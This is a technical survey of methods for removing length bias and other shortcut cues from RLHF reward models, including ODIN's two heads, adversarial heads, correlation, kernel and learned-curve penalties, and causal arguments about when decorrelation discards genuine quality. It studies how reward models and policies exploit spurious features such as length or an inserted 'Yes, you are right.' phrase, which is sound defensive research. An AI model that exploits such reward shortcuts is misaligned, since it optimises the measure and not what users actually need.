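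Because nobody has to measure the shortcut, the bias model can also absorb cues that are hard to count. But nothing makes it learn length in particular, so it may absorb anything that is easy to learn from noisy text, including evidence of quality, such as whether an answer is on topic. When Shen and colleagues tested four model sizes, the bias model's label accuracy rose from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion, and it was always within a percentage point of the main model's. Length is equally predictive at every model size, so the larger bias models must have learned much more than length.

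The main model also kept most of its dependence on length. The Pearson correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30 with one starting model, from 0.28 to 0.22 with another and from 0.18 to 0.15 with a third. Reinforcement learning with the third model produced responses about 15% shorter than those produced with an ordinary reward model. Human judges preferred the shorter responses in 57% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. Shen and colleagues accept that their method reduces length bias without eliminating it.

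For reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution, *CoLD* (2025) subtracts a fixed penalty per token and trains a bias estimator to capture verbose phrasing that a token count would miss. The penalty doesn't depend on how the estimator divides style from substance, but someone has to choose its size.

### A head that decides how much length counts

A bias model can also do harm when the shortcut is reliable for some inputs and not for others. Clark and colleagues showed this with artificial data. They took a task of assigning sentence pairs to one of three classes and added a marker at the start of the second sentence that usually gave away the class. In a fifth of the examples the marker was random, and a second marker, which the bias model ignored, identified those examples. The main model learned to cancel the bias model's prediction in those cases, which left it with the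 opposite bias. Used alone, it gave the class indicated by the random marker an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it a third.

The same could happen with length. If labelers favour long answers to requests for essays but not to factual questions, and the length head rewards length equally for both, the quality head can improve the fit by penalising length on factual questions. That penalty remains after the developer discards the length head. The developer could detect the penalty by measuring the slope of score on length for factual questions alone.

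Clark and colleagues eliminated the overcorrection in their test by multiplying the bias model's contribution by a learned weight that depends on the input. The weight was about 1.9 when the marker was informative and zero when it was random. But on some other datasets, the main model learned the bias and the weight fell to zero for every input, so they added a penalty to discourage this.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, use a similar weight in a reward model called ALBM, for a different purpose. They argue that people want detail in reply to some prompts and a direct answer to others, such as a question about what makes garlic taste hot. ALBM adds to the quality and length heads a third head that reads only the prompt:

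r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + p(x) · r_L(x, y).

The weight p(x) sets how much the length score counts for that prompt. Unlike ODIN, ALBM keeps the length score in the final reward.

ALBM trains the quality head and the length head separately on the preference labels, in addition to training the combined score. This encourages the quality head to stay informative, because it has to predict the labels without the length head. However, the two scores are then no longer parts of a single reward. If each head fits the worked pair by itself with a gap of 0.8, and p(x) is 1, the total gap is 1.6, and the predicted probability of the recorded choice rises from 69% to 83%. The loss on the combined score works against this double counting. The separate loss also encourages the quality head to use length wherever length predicts the labels, while a correlation term like ODIN's discourages this.

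The case for ALBM is strongest when labelers' preference for length reflects what they need. But the prompt head learns from the same labels as the rest of the model. If labelers pick the longer essay because they don't have time to read either one, p(x) will be high for essay prompts, just as it would be if the longer essays were better. Checking p(x) across many prompts can reveal two other failures. If it is near zero everywhere, the length head has almost no effect, and if it stays close to the same nonzero value, the model has learned an ordinary length bonus.

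### A head that tries to predict the attribute

ODIN's length head encourages the shared network to represent length clearly, so that one head can absorb it. An adversarial head also tries to predict the unwanted attribute, but the shared network is trained to make that prediction fail. If no predictor can recover the attribute from the hidden state, no reward head can use it, linearly or nonlinearly.

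In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) applied this to labelers' objectives instead of length. In HH-RLHF, one group of people asked for help and judged which response was more helpful, while another tried to provoke harmful replies and judged which was less harmful. Each kind of prompt therefore goes with one objective. A reward model can learn to judge the same property of a response differently depending on the kind of prompt, and then misjudge cases where a labeler has the other objective. A fixed bonus for one kind of prompt would not cause this, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and the bonus would cancel.

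Their model has a shared network, a reward head for each objective and an adversary that predicts the objective from the shared features. The adversary minimises its prediction loss. The rest of the model minimises

reward loss − λ · adversary's loss,

so the shared network gains when the adversary does badly. The coefficient λ sets how much this counts.

The experiment used an existing version of the data with artificial labels for the missing combinations, and varied how often prompt and objective matched. The adversary improved accuracy on mismatched examples, most when prompt and objective were strongly but not perfectly linked. When the two matched in every training example, all the models scored below 55% on mismatched ones. An adversary can't separate two things that always occur together in the data, so to separate length from quality, the training pairs must include good short answers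 and bad long ones.

An adversary may perform no better than chance because it is too weak or badly trained. A better test of whether the shortcut has been removed is to freeze the shared features after training and fit a new, stronger predictor to them. The method can also remove too much. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues warn that the features behind a shortcut may include information that the task needs. They point to an earlier adversarial method that lowered accuracy on a test set chosen to be less biased. Removing all information about length from a reward model may also remove information about how much an answer covers.

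*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an adversary without specifying which attribute is the shortcut. Its model, CausalRM, divides the hidden state into two parts and feeds only the first to the reward head. The adversary is trained to predict preferences from the second part, and training removes from that part whatever helps the adversary. In principle, this is a poor way to isolate a shortcut. A shortcut predicts the preference labels by definition, so adversarial training removes it from the second part, while the preference loss favors keeping it in the first.

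CausalRM nevertheless did well in a test with an artificial shortcut. The researchers added the same opening phrase to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. Compared with training on the original data, this lowered accuracy on test pairs where the phrase was uninformative by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. InfoRM is an earlier model that limits how much information reaches the reward head but has no adversary. CausalRM also has such a limit, which probably explains most of its advantage over the ordinary model.

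### Heads that add supervision

Many reward models have extra heads for purposes other than absorbing a shortcut. Some predict ratings of attributes such as correctness or coherence. Others still predict the next token, the language model's original task, which helps preserve what the network learned before reward training. These heads give the shared network more to learn from, and a developer may keep or discard them after training.

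Separate labels for each head can help a great deal. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiments, a model with one head for each objective clearly outperformed a single-head model that received the objective as an input, even without an adversary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also uses extra labels, in a reward model with a second output for how much opinions of a response vary. Pairwise preferences alone can't determine both outputs. Adding labels for whether individual responses exceed two fixed levels of quality makes both identifiable, and in a simulation the model recovered them.

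A supervisory head doesn't remove a shortcut from the main score. If a developer adds a head that predicts verbosity ratings and changes nothing else, the main head still learns from the same labels with the same loss, so training favors using length as much as before. The new head may even make length easier to use, because it trains the shared network to represent verbosity. When this approach fails, the verbosity head typically predicts its ratings well while the main score still depends on length.

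## Adding a correlation penalty and knowing what it leaves behind

The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine how the reward is split between two heads, so separate loss terms are needed to move the preference for length out of the quality head. These terms usually use correlations, which are easy to compute. But a quality head can have zero correlation with length and still score the longer response higher in every pair.

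### ODIN's full objective

Chen and colleagues define a length term for a group of responses:

D = |ρ(r_Q, ℓ)| − ρ(r_L, ℓ),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation and ℓ the number of tokens. D falls as the quality head's correlation with length approaches zero from either side, and as the length head's correlation approaches 1. The complete objective is

loss = Bradley–Terry loss on (r_Q + r_L) + λ_L · D(preferred) + λ_L · D(rejected) + λ_O · |w_Q · w_L|.

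The last term is zero when the two weight vectors are perpendicular. Chen and colleagues set both λ_L and λ_O to 1, without much tuning.

The lowest possible value of D is −1. If both groups of responses reach it with the same slope, the length head is a straight line, a + b·ℓ, and the quality head is the total score minus that line. The Bradley–Terry loss allows this because it constrains only the total. The quality head then gives the same scores as an ordinary reward model with a fixed amount subtracted for every token. Training may end somewhere else, since it uses small batches and also changes the hidden states that both heads use.

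The correlation terms do not depend on quality, and a head that produced random numbers would satisfy them. *CoLD*, which uses similar terms for steps of mathematical solutions, warns that correlation constraints alone can produce a reward model that ignores correctness. It therefore keeps a separate loss that compares the combined score with the correct labels.

### How the penalty acts on a batch

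Let u_i be the score of response i and z_i its length, each measured in standard deviations from the batch average. With n responses, and a standard deviation of s for the scores,

∂ρ/∂r_i = (z_i − ρ·u_i) / (n·s).

When the correlation is small and positive, gradient descent on |ρ| therefore lowers the scores of long responses and raises those of short ones, roughly in proportion to their distance from the average length. This pull stays at full strength as the correlation approaches zero and reverses direction when the correlation changes sign.

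*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) squares the correlation instead, which multiplies the gradient by 2ρ and so weakens the penalty as the correlation nears zero. The penalty weight rises from 0.01 to 0.1 during the first half of training, then falls to 0.06. At a correlation of 0.5, the penalty's gradient is at most a tenth as strong as ODIN's. The method penalises several features together, including length, vocabulary variety and sycophancy as rated by GPT-4o. The extracted features also include helpfulness, which a reward model ought to track.

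Both methods estimate the correlation from the current batch. If the quality head's scores are unrelated to length, the estimate has a standard error of 1/√(n − 1), or about 0.09 for ODIN's batch size of 128, and |ρ| still averages about 0.07. If the true correlation is 0.05, roughly 29% of batches give an estimate with the wrong sign, and on those batches the penalty pushes the scores in the wrong direction. With a true correlation of 0.2, this happens in about 1% of batches. The penalty therefore reliably removes large correlations but is slow to remove small ones.

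Splitting a batch across several processors makes the correlation estimates noisier if each processor computes its own. The Bradley–Terry loss is an average over pairs, so processors can compute it separately and average their results, but a correlation can't be split this way. ODIN's training used eight processors, and with 16 responses on each, the separate correlations would have had a standard error of 0.26. Chen and colleagues therefore gather the scores and lengths from all eight before computing the correlation.

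A single batch also provides little evidence about whether the penalty has worked, because showing that a correlation lies within 0.02 of zero takes about 10,000 independent responses.

### Curved dependence on length

Two quantities can have zero correlation and still depend on each other. Suppose five responses have 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, and each one's score is minus the squared distance from the average length, measured in hundreds of words. The scores are then −4, −1, 0, −1 and −4. Their correlation with length is zero because the rise up to 300 words cancels the fall beyond it. Yet length alone determines every score, and best-of-n selection would always return the 300-word response. Independence does imply zero correlation, so in the causal analysis of *RRM* (2024), ODIN's decorrelation is a necessary condition for conditional independence from length, but not a sufficient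 one.

Real reward models have nonlinear biases. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) plots score against length for an ordinary reward model. The score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly.

Suppose, as a simplified version of this curve, that length adds 0.5 to the score of a 50-token response and 1 to the scores of responses with 100, 150, 200 and 250 tokens. The best-fitting straight line rises by 0.002 per token. Subtracting it leaves −0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1, which have zero correlation with length. The 100-token response still leads the 50-token one by 0.4, and it now leads the 250-token one by 0.3, although their length bonuses were equal before the correction. With β = 0.1, reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of the 100-token response by about 55 relative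 to the 50-token one and by about 20 relative to the 250-token one. The correction removes the average trend but creates a new preference for brevity among responses of 100 tokens or more.

Chen and colleagues report that the quality head's rank correlations with length were also near zero. This is evidence against a score that rises steadily with length, but the score could still rise and then fall as length increases.

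### Perpendicular weights and correlated outputs

The orthogonality term acts on the heads' weights, and perpendicular weights do not guarantee uncorrelated outputs. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, then

Cov(r_Q, r_L) = w_Qᵀ Σ w_L.

This is proportional to the dot product w_Q · w_L for every choice of weights only if all hidden features have the same variance and are uncorrelated with each other.

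Suppose the hidden state has two features, h₁ for useful detail and h₂ for length. Each feature has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If the quality head has weights w_Q = (1, 0) and the length head has weights w_L = (0, 1), the weights are perpendicular, but the heads output h₁ and h₂, which have a correlation of 0.8. To remove this correlation while w_L stays fixed, the quality head must have weights proportional to (1, −0.8), which are not perpendicular to w_L. With weights (1, −0.8), the covariance between its output and h₂ is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

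In this example, the orthogonality term works against the result it is meant to support. Changing the length head's weights to (0.8, 1) makes the two vectors perpendicular, and the length head still has a correlation of 0.96 with length. But the change also raises the correlation between the two heads' outputs from 0 to 0.28.

The network can avoid this conflict by changing the hidden states. Chen and colleagues expect it to learn perpendicular directions for quality and length, and they found that adding the term reduced the correlation with length a little further. The term may therefore help in practice, but it is a poor measure of separation because it depends on the units of the hidden features. Doubling a feature and halving both heads' weights on it leaves every score the same but changes the dot product. Shrinking either weight vector also lowers the term without separating quality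 from length.

### Prompt-only offsets that hide a preference for length

A score offset that depends only on the prompt cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, but it changes a correlation computed across prompts. Suppose prompt A has responses of 100 and 200 words with scores of 0 and 1, and prompt B has responses of 300 and 400 words with scores of −0.5 and 0.5. The longer response scores one point higher in both pairs, but the pooled correlation is zero because the covariance within prompts is +25 and the covariance between the prompts' averages is −25.

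Only the offset of −0.5 for prompt B lowers the pooled correlation. Without it, both prompts would have scores of 0 and 1, and the correlation would be 0.45. The gradient formula shows how a penalty on that correlation would change the scores if each could move freely. For these four responses, z_i − ρ·u_i is −0.89 for both responses to prompt A and +0.89 for both responses to prompt B. The first step of gradient descent would therefore raise both of A's scores and lower both of B's by the same amount, leaving the gap within each prompt unchanged. Later steps would also narrow the gaps. The Bradley–Terry loss counteracts this narrowing if labelers prefer longer responses, but it does not counteract the offsets.

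Offsets unrelated to length can also lower the penalty, because they increase the standard deviation of the scores, which is in the denominator of the correlation. If they triple the standard deviation, the correlation falls to a third of its value, but the order of any two responses to the same prompt stays the same.

In a two-head model, the objective therefore does not determine how much of the length preference leaves the quality head. The length head could take a tenth of it and still have a correlation of 1 with length, since correlation does not depend on slope. The quality head would keep the other nine tenths, and offsets would cancel its pooled correlation with length.

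This argument is derived from the formulas, and only experiments can show whether training finds such solutions. The network would have to predict from the prompt how long the responses are likely to be, which is easy when the prompt requests an essay or a one-word answer and harder for most others. The offsets have to be larger when prompts differ less in typical response length. Lamparth and colleagues measured clear within-prompt correlations after a correction that had nearly removed the pooled correlation, though that correction was applied to finished scores, not during training.

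### Separate correlations for preferred and rejected responses

ODIN computes D separately for the preferred and rejected responses in a batch. Preferred responses tend to be longer, and any useful score is higher for them on average, so pooling the two groups would produce a positive correlation between score and length even if the score is uncorrelated with length within each group.

The separate terms do not close the loophole, as another derivation shows. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses, with equal variances and a correlation of κ between them. Give each response half of its length advantage over the other, minus k times the pair's mean length:

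r₁ = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)/2 − k·(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)/2,

r₂ = (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)/2 − k·(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)/2.

The covariance of r₁ with ℓ₁ is σ²·[(1 − κ) − k·(1 + κ)]/2, where σ² is the variance of the lengths, and r₂ and ℓ₂ have the same covariance. Both covariances are zero when k = (1 − κ)/(1 + κ). Even then, r₁ − r₂ = ℓ₁ − ℓ₂, so the longer response always gets the higher reward.

The example uses four pairs. The correlation between the two lengths is 0.6, so k is 0.25. The scores in the table are in hundreds of words, with a constant added.

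| Prompt | Preferred: words | Preferred: score | Rejected: words | Rejected: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 1 | 150 | 0 |
| A | 150 | 0 | 250 | 1 |
| B | 450 | 0.5 | 350 | −0.5 |
| B | 350 | −0.5 | 450 | 0.5 |

Length and score are uncorrelated among the preferred responses and among the rejected ones. Yet the score depends only on length and the prompt, and it agrees with just half of the labels.

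A reward model scores one response at a time, so it cannot use the other response's length, but it can estimate the average length μ(x) of responses to a prompt. Let η be the share of the variance in length that lies between prompts. If η is the same in both groups, the score ℓ − μ(x)/η, where ℓ is the response's length, is uncorrelated with length in each group, yet it always ranks the longer response higher. Again, only experiments can show how closely a trained quality head approximates this score.

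### Centring within prompts

The direct remedy for offsets is to penalise the within-prompt correlation. With two responses per prompt, subtracting the prompt's averages leaves half of the difference between them, so the correlation becomes

ρ_within = Σ Δr·Δℓ / √(Σ Δr² · Σ Δℓ²),

where Δr and Δℓ are the differences in score and length, and the sums run over the pairs in a batch. It equals 1 both in the example with two prompts and in the table, so a penalty on it would act at full strength.

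The formula correctly uses Δr and Δℓ without subtracting their averages. If the preferred response is always 100 words longer and scores one point higher, both differences are constant. Pearson correlation would subtract those constants and reduce every difference to zero, leaving nothing to measure.

Centring also constrains the split between ODIN's heads more tightly, because offsets can no longer cancel a length preference that the quality head keeps. For corrections made after training, Lamparth and colleagues prove that prompt-only offsets in the scores do not change the optimal policy if the correction is centred, which is not true of the pooled version.

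The noise is about the same as before, since 128 pairs give 128 differences. The main drawback is that the penalty now acts on the score gaps that the quality head has to use. Where longer responses to a prompt really are better, it also discourages the head from using that information. The penalty still measures only linear correlation averaged over prompts, so it can miss nonlinear dependence and opposite preferences on different prompts.

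### Kernel measures of dependence

Kernel measures can detect curved dependence. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) tests whether responses of similar length also have similar scores. *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2019) uses it to train regression models whose errors are independent of their inputs, and computes it on a batch of m examples as

HSIC = tr(K H R H) / (m − 1)².

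For a reward model, K would hold the similarity in length between each pair of responses, and R would hold their similarity in score. The matrix H subtracts averages, and tr sums the diagonal. If the similarity of two values is their product, HSIC equals the squared covariance, so a covariance penalty is a special case. With a Gaussian kernel, where similarity falls off smoothly with distance, the population HSIC is zero only if score and length are independent.

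Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply another kernel measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), to reward models. MMD compares two distributions by finding the function, within a class set by the kernel, whose average differs most between them. They sort responses into bins by length, and their penalty is the sum of the MMDs between the score distributions of each pair of bins. In the hump example, bins for short, medium and long responses would have average scores of −2.5, 0 and −2.5, so the penalty would detect the dependence that correlation missed.

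Their goal is counterfactual invariance, meaning that a response's score would stay the same if only its length changed. Since they have no responses altered only in length, they enforce independence between score and length, which they state is only a necessary condition for invariance.

The offset problem can persist even when score and length are independent across prompts. Suppose typical lengths are normally distributed across prompts, and individual lengths are normally distributed around them. Then the score ℓ − μ(x)/η is independent of length over the whole pool, because jointly normal quantities with zero correlation are independent. Pooled HSIC and MMD would both be zero, but the longer response would still win every pair. A kernel measure can address both curves and offsets only if it compares responses to the same prompt, which requires more than two responses per prompt.

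One result suggests that training does not rely on offsets alone. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt and ranked them by score. Shorter responses ranked higher under models trained with a larger MMD weight, so the pooled penalty had changed the order within prompts. The ranking does not show whether the largest weights removed the length bias or reversed it.

The researchers also applied MMD separately to preferred and rejected responses, with mixed results. In one test, they added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones, then trained language models with the resulting rewards. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase for 93% of test prompts, compared with 63% for pooled MMD and 20% for separate MMD. In another test, they made every positive film review in the training data mention a particular concept,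 such as music or acting. On reviews that mentioned the concept, the final models averaged 74% accuracy with an ordinary reward model, 88% with pooled MMD and 58% with separate MMD.

Kernel penalties require more choices than a correlation penalty because the developer has to set the kernel width and, for MMD, the bins. Ten bins split a batch of 128 into groups of about 13 and require 45 pairwise comparisons. If the kernel width is fixed, shrinking all the scores also lowers the penalty, so the developer has to monitor the scores' scale.

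Ye and colleagues use a kernel differently, to subtract a term from the score gap inside the Bradley–Terry loss. The term is largest when the two responses have similar shortcut features. Pairs of similar length therefore need a larger gap to reach the same loss, which gives them more influence on training. The effect is small, since even at the highest weight they use, 0.1, the gradient on a pair with a gap of 0.8 rises from 0.310 to at most 0.332. Their correlation penalty probably accounts for more of the method's effect.

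### Predicting length from the hidden states

An adversarial penalty trains a predictor to find the shortcut instead of fixing a formula for dependence in advance. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, apply this to pairs. Their predictor receives the hidden states of both responses and estimates a relative attribute b, such as which response is longer. For pair i, with hidden states H_i, the penalty is

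log q(b_i | H_i) − average over j of log q(b_j | H_i),

where q is the predicted probability and j runs over all pairs in the batch. This measures how much better the prediction fits the pair's own attribute than attributes taken from other pairs. Suppose each answer is correct for half of the pairs. A predictor that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 produces a penalty of 1.10, and one that always gives 0.5 produces zero. The paper's printed loss has an extra minus sign, which would reward predictability if someone implemented it literally, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.

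The averaged penalty estimates an upper bound on the mutual information between the hidden states and the attribute, which measures nonlinear as well as linear dependence. The score gap is a function of the hidden states, so it can't contain more information than they do about which response is longer. Because the attribute compares two responses to the same prompt, offsets that depend only on the prompt don't help satisfy the penalty.

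The bound is reliable only if the predictor is accurate. Li and colleagues therefore update the predictor for several steps on each batch before updating the reward model, which adds computation. Their penalty, like other adversarial ones, can also remove useful information along with the shortcut. They argue that MMD has a similar problem because it can force different kinds of responses to have the same scores. But they describe MMD as matching preferred with rejected responses, while Wang and colleagues use it to match bins of responses with different lengths.

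Some adversarial methods train the features and the adversary in a single pass. Yang and colleagues place a gradient reversal layer between the hidden features and the adversary. The layer passes the features on unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation, so a step that improves the adversary also changes the features to make the adversary's task harder. Their full objective has four penalty weights, compared with two in ODIN.

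### FiMi-RM's learned bias curve

Zhao and colleagues keep the Pearson correlation but replace length with a learned function of length. Their method, FiMi-RM, begins by training an ordinary reward model, which picks up a length bias. A small network then learns the shape of that bias by predicting a score f(ℓ) from the response's length alone, encoded as 32 numbers. Its training maximises |ρ(r, f(ℓ))| while holding the reward model fixed.

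In the final stage, the two models take turns. The small network trains for eight steps to follow the current bias, and then the reward model trains for eight steps on

Bradley–Terry loss + |ρ(r, f(ℓ))|,

with f held fixed. If a linear bias disappears but a curved one remains, the small network can learn the new curve and the reward model can then remove it. In the authors' tests, this gave more even accuracy than ODIN between pairs with longer and shorter preferred responses.

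The highest correlation that any function of length can reach is the square root of the share of score variance that length explains:

max over f of |ρ(r, f(ℓ))| = √(Var(average of r given ℓ) / Var(r)).

It is zero only when responses of every length have the same average score. FiMi-RM therefore detects the hump and the flattening curve if the small network fits them well. FiMi-RM's batches of 16 make detection harder, because a correlation over 16 independent values has a standard error of 0.26, about three times the standard error for ODIN's batches.

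Even when short and long responses have the same average score, the spread of scores can depend on length. Suppose short responses score −1 or 1 and long ones −2 or 2, with equal probability. Both groups average zero, so no function of length correlates with the score. But best-of-n selection picks the highest score, so with enough samples it will almost always return a long response. HSIC and MMD with a Gaussian kernel would detect this difference. FiMi-RM also fits its curve across prompts, so prompt-only offsets can mask a preference for length, just as they can with ODIN.

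Zhao and colleagues also question whether a correlation of zero is the right target, since people sometimes explicitly ask for more detail.

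## Working out when decorrelation also removes genuine signal

Zero correlation between score and length is the right target only if quality is unrelated to length. If good answers tend to be longer, a penalty that drives the correlation to zero also removes part of what people value. A model with two features illustrates both cases and shows why we cannot distinguish them using preference data.

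### Two explanations for the same labels

Suppose that each response has a length ℓ and a merit u that is unrelated to length, such as whether its facts are right. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, so prompt-only offsets play no part. Annotators always choose the response with the higher value of

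t = u + 0.5ℓ.

In case A, quality is u alone. Each standard deviation of extra length raises the annotators' judgement by half a unit but doesn't change quality. In case B, quality is t. Longer answers contain more of what the reader needs, and the annotators judge them without bias. The correlation between quality and length is then 0.5/√1.25 = 0.447.

In both cases, a reward model that fits the labels perfectly ranks responses by t. Among weighted sums of u and ℓ, only multiples of u are uncorrelated with length, so successful decorrelation leaves a score that ranks by u. Suppose one response has average length and a merit of 0.3, and another is one standard deviation longer and has a merit of 0. The annotators choose the longer one because its t is 0.5 and the shorter one's is 0.3. After decorrelation, the model ranks the shorter one higher because it has more merit. This reversal corrects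 a mistake in case A and introduces one in case B.

| | Label accuracy, both cases | Gold accuracy, case A | Gold accuracy, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before decorrelation | 100% | 85.2% | 100% |
| After decorrelation | 85.2% | 100% | 85.2% |

The texts, lengths and choices have the same joint distribution in both cases. The cases differ only in which quantity counts as quality, and a preference dataset does not record that. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would therefore not help distinguish them.

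### Deriving the change in accuracy

Write ρ for the correlation between t and length. For two responses, let U be the difference in merit and V the difference in length, each divided by its standard deviation. The difference in t, scaled in the same way, is

cos θ · U + sin θ · V, where sin θ = ρ.

Since U and V are independent and normal, the point (U, V) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The decorrelated score depends on the sign of U, and the annotators' choice depends on the sign of the sum. These signs differ inside two opposite wedges of the plane, each with angle θ, which together cover 2θ of the full 2π. The share of pairs on which the two rankings disagree is therefore

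θ/π = arcsin(ρ)/π.

Label accuracy falls by this amount in both cases, while gold accuracy rises by the same amount in case A and falls by it in case B. In every pair where the rankings disagree, the annotators chose the longer response. The loss also equals the longer response's share of wins minus one half.

| ρ | Pairs won by the longer response | Label accuracy after decorrelation | Change in gold accuracy, case A | Change in gold accuracy, case B |
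|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56.4% | 93.6% | +6.4 points | −6.4 points |
| 0.4 | 63.1% | 86.9% | +13.1 points | −13.1 points |
| 0.6 | 70.5% | 79.5% | +20.5 points | −20.5 points |

### Why label accuracy is a poor guide

In case A, label accuracy falls after the penalty is added even though the correction is perfect, so a developer who sees the fall may wrongly conclude that the penalty has damaged the reward model.

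A small fall in label accuracy is no more informative, because label noise hides most of the change. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. If each labeler adds an independent, normally distributed error to t, that rate of agreement implies a score ranking exactly by t would match 80.2% of the labels. With ρ = 0.447, decorrelation lowers this to 75.9%, a fall of only 4.3 points, while gold accuracy still rises or falls by 14.8 points.

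Label accuracy can also stay level because the penalty has removed nothing. When the penalty is computed over responses pooled across prompts, a quality head can satisfy it by adding offsets to its scores that depend only on the prompt. Within each prompt, the head still scores longer responses higher, so it agrees with the labels as often as before.

Bias and genuine signal can also occur together. Suppose length adds 0.25 to quality and annotators' bias toward length adds another 0.25. Gold accuracy is then 93.0% before decorrelation and 92.2% afterwards. Full decorrelation improves on the original score only if bias accounts for more than about 53% of the slope. Subtracting half of the slope would raise gold accuracy to 100%, but we cannot tell from the labels that half is the right share.

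Fairness researchers met the same problem earlier. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) constructs two scenarios with a protected attribute, such as race, in place of length. In one, the most accurate score combines a relevant record, such as driving history, with the attribute or a stand-in for it, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the score uses only income, which differs between groups and directly predicts whether someone repays a loan. The outcome, the attribute, the original score and the corrected score have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so no test based on these quantities can show whether the original score amounted to profiling. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) starts from this result and argues for adding causal assumptions, which can express the difference between the scenarios.

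### Partialling out length

If someone measured the useful content of each response, regression could separate the two cases. Write c for content, and suppose that c = κℓ + e, where e is unrelated to length. Let the annotators judge by t = a·c + b·ℓ. Substituting for c gives

t = a·e + (aκ + b)·ℓ.

A regression of t on length alone estimates the whole slope, aκ + b. A regression on both length and content estimates b, the effect of length when content stays the same. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, we get the same estimate of b if we regress t and length separately on content, then regress the residuals of t on the residuals of length. Statisticians call this partialling out content.

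A correlation penalty removes the whole slope. That is right in case A, where aκ = 0 and b = 0.5, but in case B, where aκ = 0.5 and b = 0, the penalty removes only genuine signal.

Lamparth and colleagues note that their standard correction for finished scores is a form of partialling out. It regresses the reward on a list of features and subtracts only the length term. If the features include content, the correction subtracts 0.5ℓ in case A and nothing in case B. The score in case B therefore keeps its correlation of 0.447 with length, as it should. If length is the only feature, the correction subtracts 0.5ℓ in both cases.

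The result therefore depends on how accurate the measure of content is. Suppose the measure in case B contains random error with the same variance as e. The regression then gives length a coefficient of 0.25 instead of zero, and the correction removes half of the genuine signal that varies with length. A nonzero coefficient may also reflect an aspect of quality missing from the list.

More content is not always better, either. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of models that judge answers about images, notes that more informative answers are usually longer, which makes case B plausible. But informativeness was itself a shortcut for these judges. Their accuracy exceeded 65% when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, but fell to slightly above chance when that share was raised to 50%.

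Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two sources of overcorrection. A correction may subtract too much of a spurious feature, which rescaling can fix, or it may target a feature that carries real information, as in case B, where rescaling generally does not help. In their causal account, length contributes to true reward directly, because longer answers can be more comprehensive, and indirectly, through features such as hedging and sycophancy.

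### Choosing the right independence condition

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the right penalty depends on how the data arose. They aim for counterfactual invariance to the unwanted attribute and derive conditions for it that ordinary data can satisfy.

When the text influences the label and a common cause links the label to the attribute, an invariant prediction must be independent of the attribute over the whole dataset. For example, when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, the type of product could be a common cause of the review's sentiment and the votes. Book reviews may be more positive than clothing reviews, and book buyers may also vote "helpful" more readily.

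When the label influences the text, as when a reviewer writes to explain a star rating, the prediction must instead be independent of the attribute among examples with the same label. The same condition applies when the text influences the label but the association comes purely from how the examples were selected. The two conditions are generally incompatible, and enforcing the wrong one may fail to produce invariance or may discard more information than necessary.

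The researchers tested this on Amazon reviews written to explain a rating. They changed the words "the" and "a" so that their form correlated with the rating, then reversed the change in test reviews. The predicted label changed in 1.4% of reviews with the penalty that fits this structure, and in 2.8% at best with the mismatched penalty. Strong versions of the mismatched penalty also greatly reduced accuracy. In another test, where the model predicted whether a product was clothing, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives than it was with no penalty.

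The condition for text that influences the label applies to preference labels, since annotators read the responses before choosing. Wang and colleagues assume that length also affects the label directly, which is case A. ODIN instead computes separate correlations for preferred and rejected responses, which resembles the condition for examples with the same label.

The choice matters even in the two-feature model. In case A, a short response needs more merit to win, so merit and length have a correlation of −0.15 among both preferred and rejected responses. For the score to be uncorrelated with length in each group, it has to keep 0.136 of the original 0.5 units per standard deviation of length. Gold accuracy is then 95.7% in case A instead of 100%. In case B it is 89.5% instead of 85.2%, because decorrelating within each group removes less genuine signal.

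Experiments have not settled whether the pooled or the separate penalty works better for reward models. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the pooled penalty gave far higher accuracy on film reviews. On shoe reviews that mentioned the concept under test, the separate penalty did better, averaging 82% accuracy against 65%. Both exceeded 97% on reviews of local businesses. They built all three datasets by the same kind of selection, so the causal structure alone does not explain the reversal. They also grouped responses by whether they were preferred, although their selection had linked the concept to the review's sentiment.

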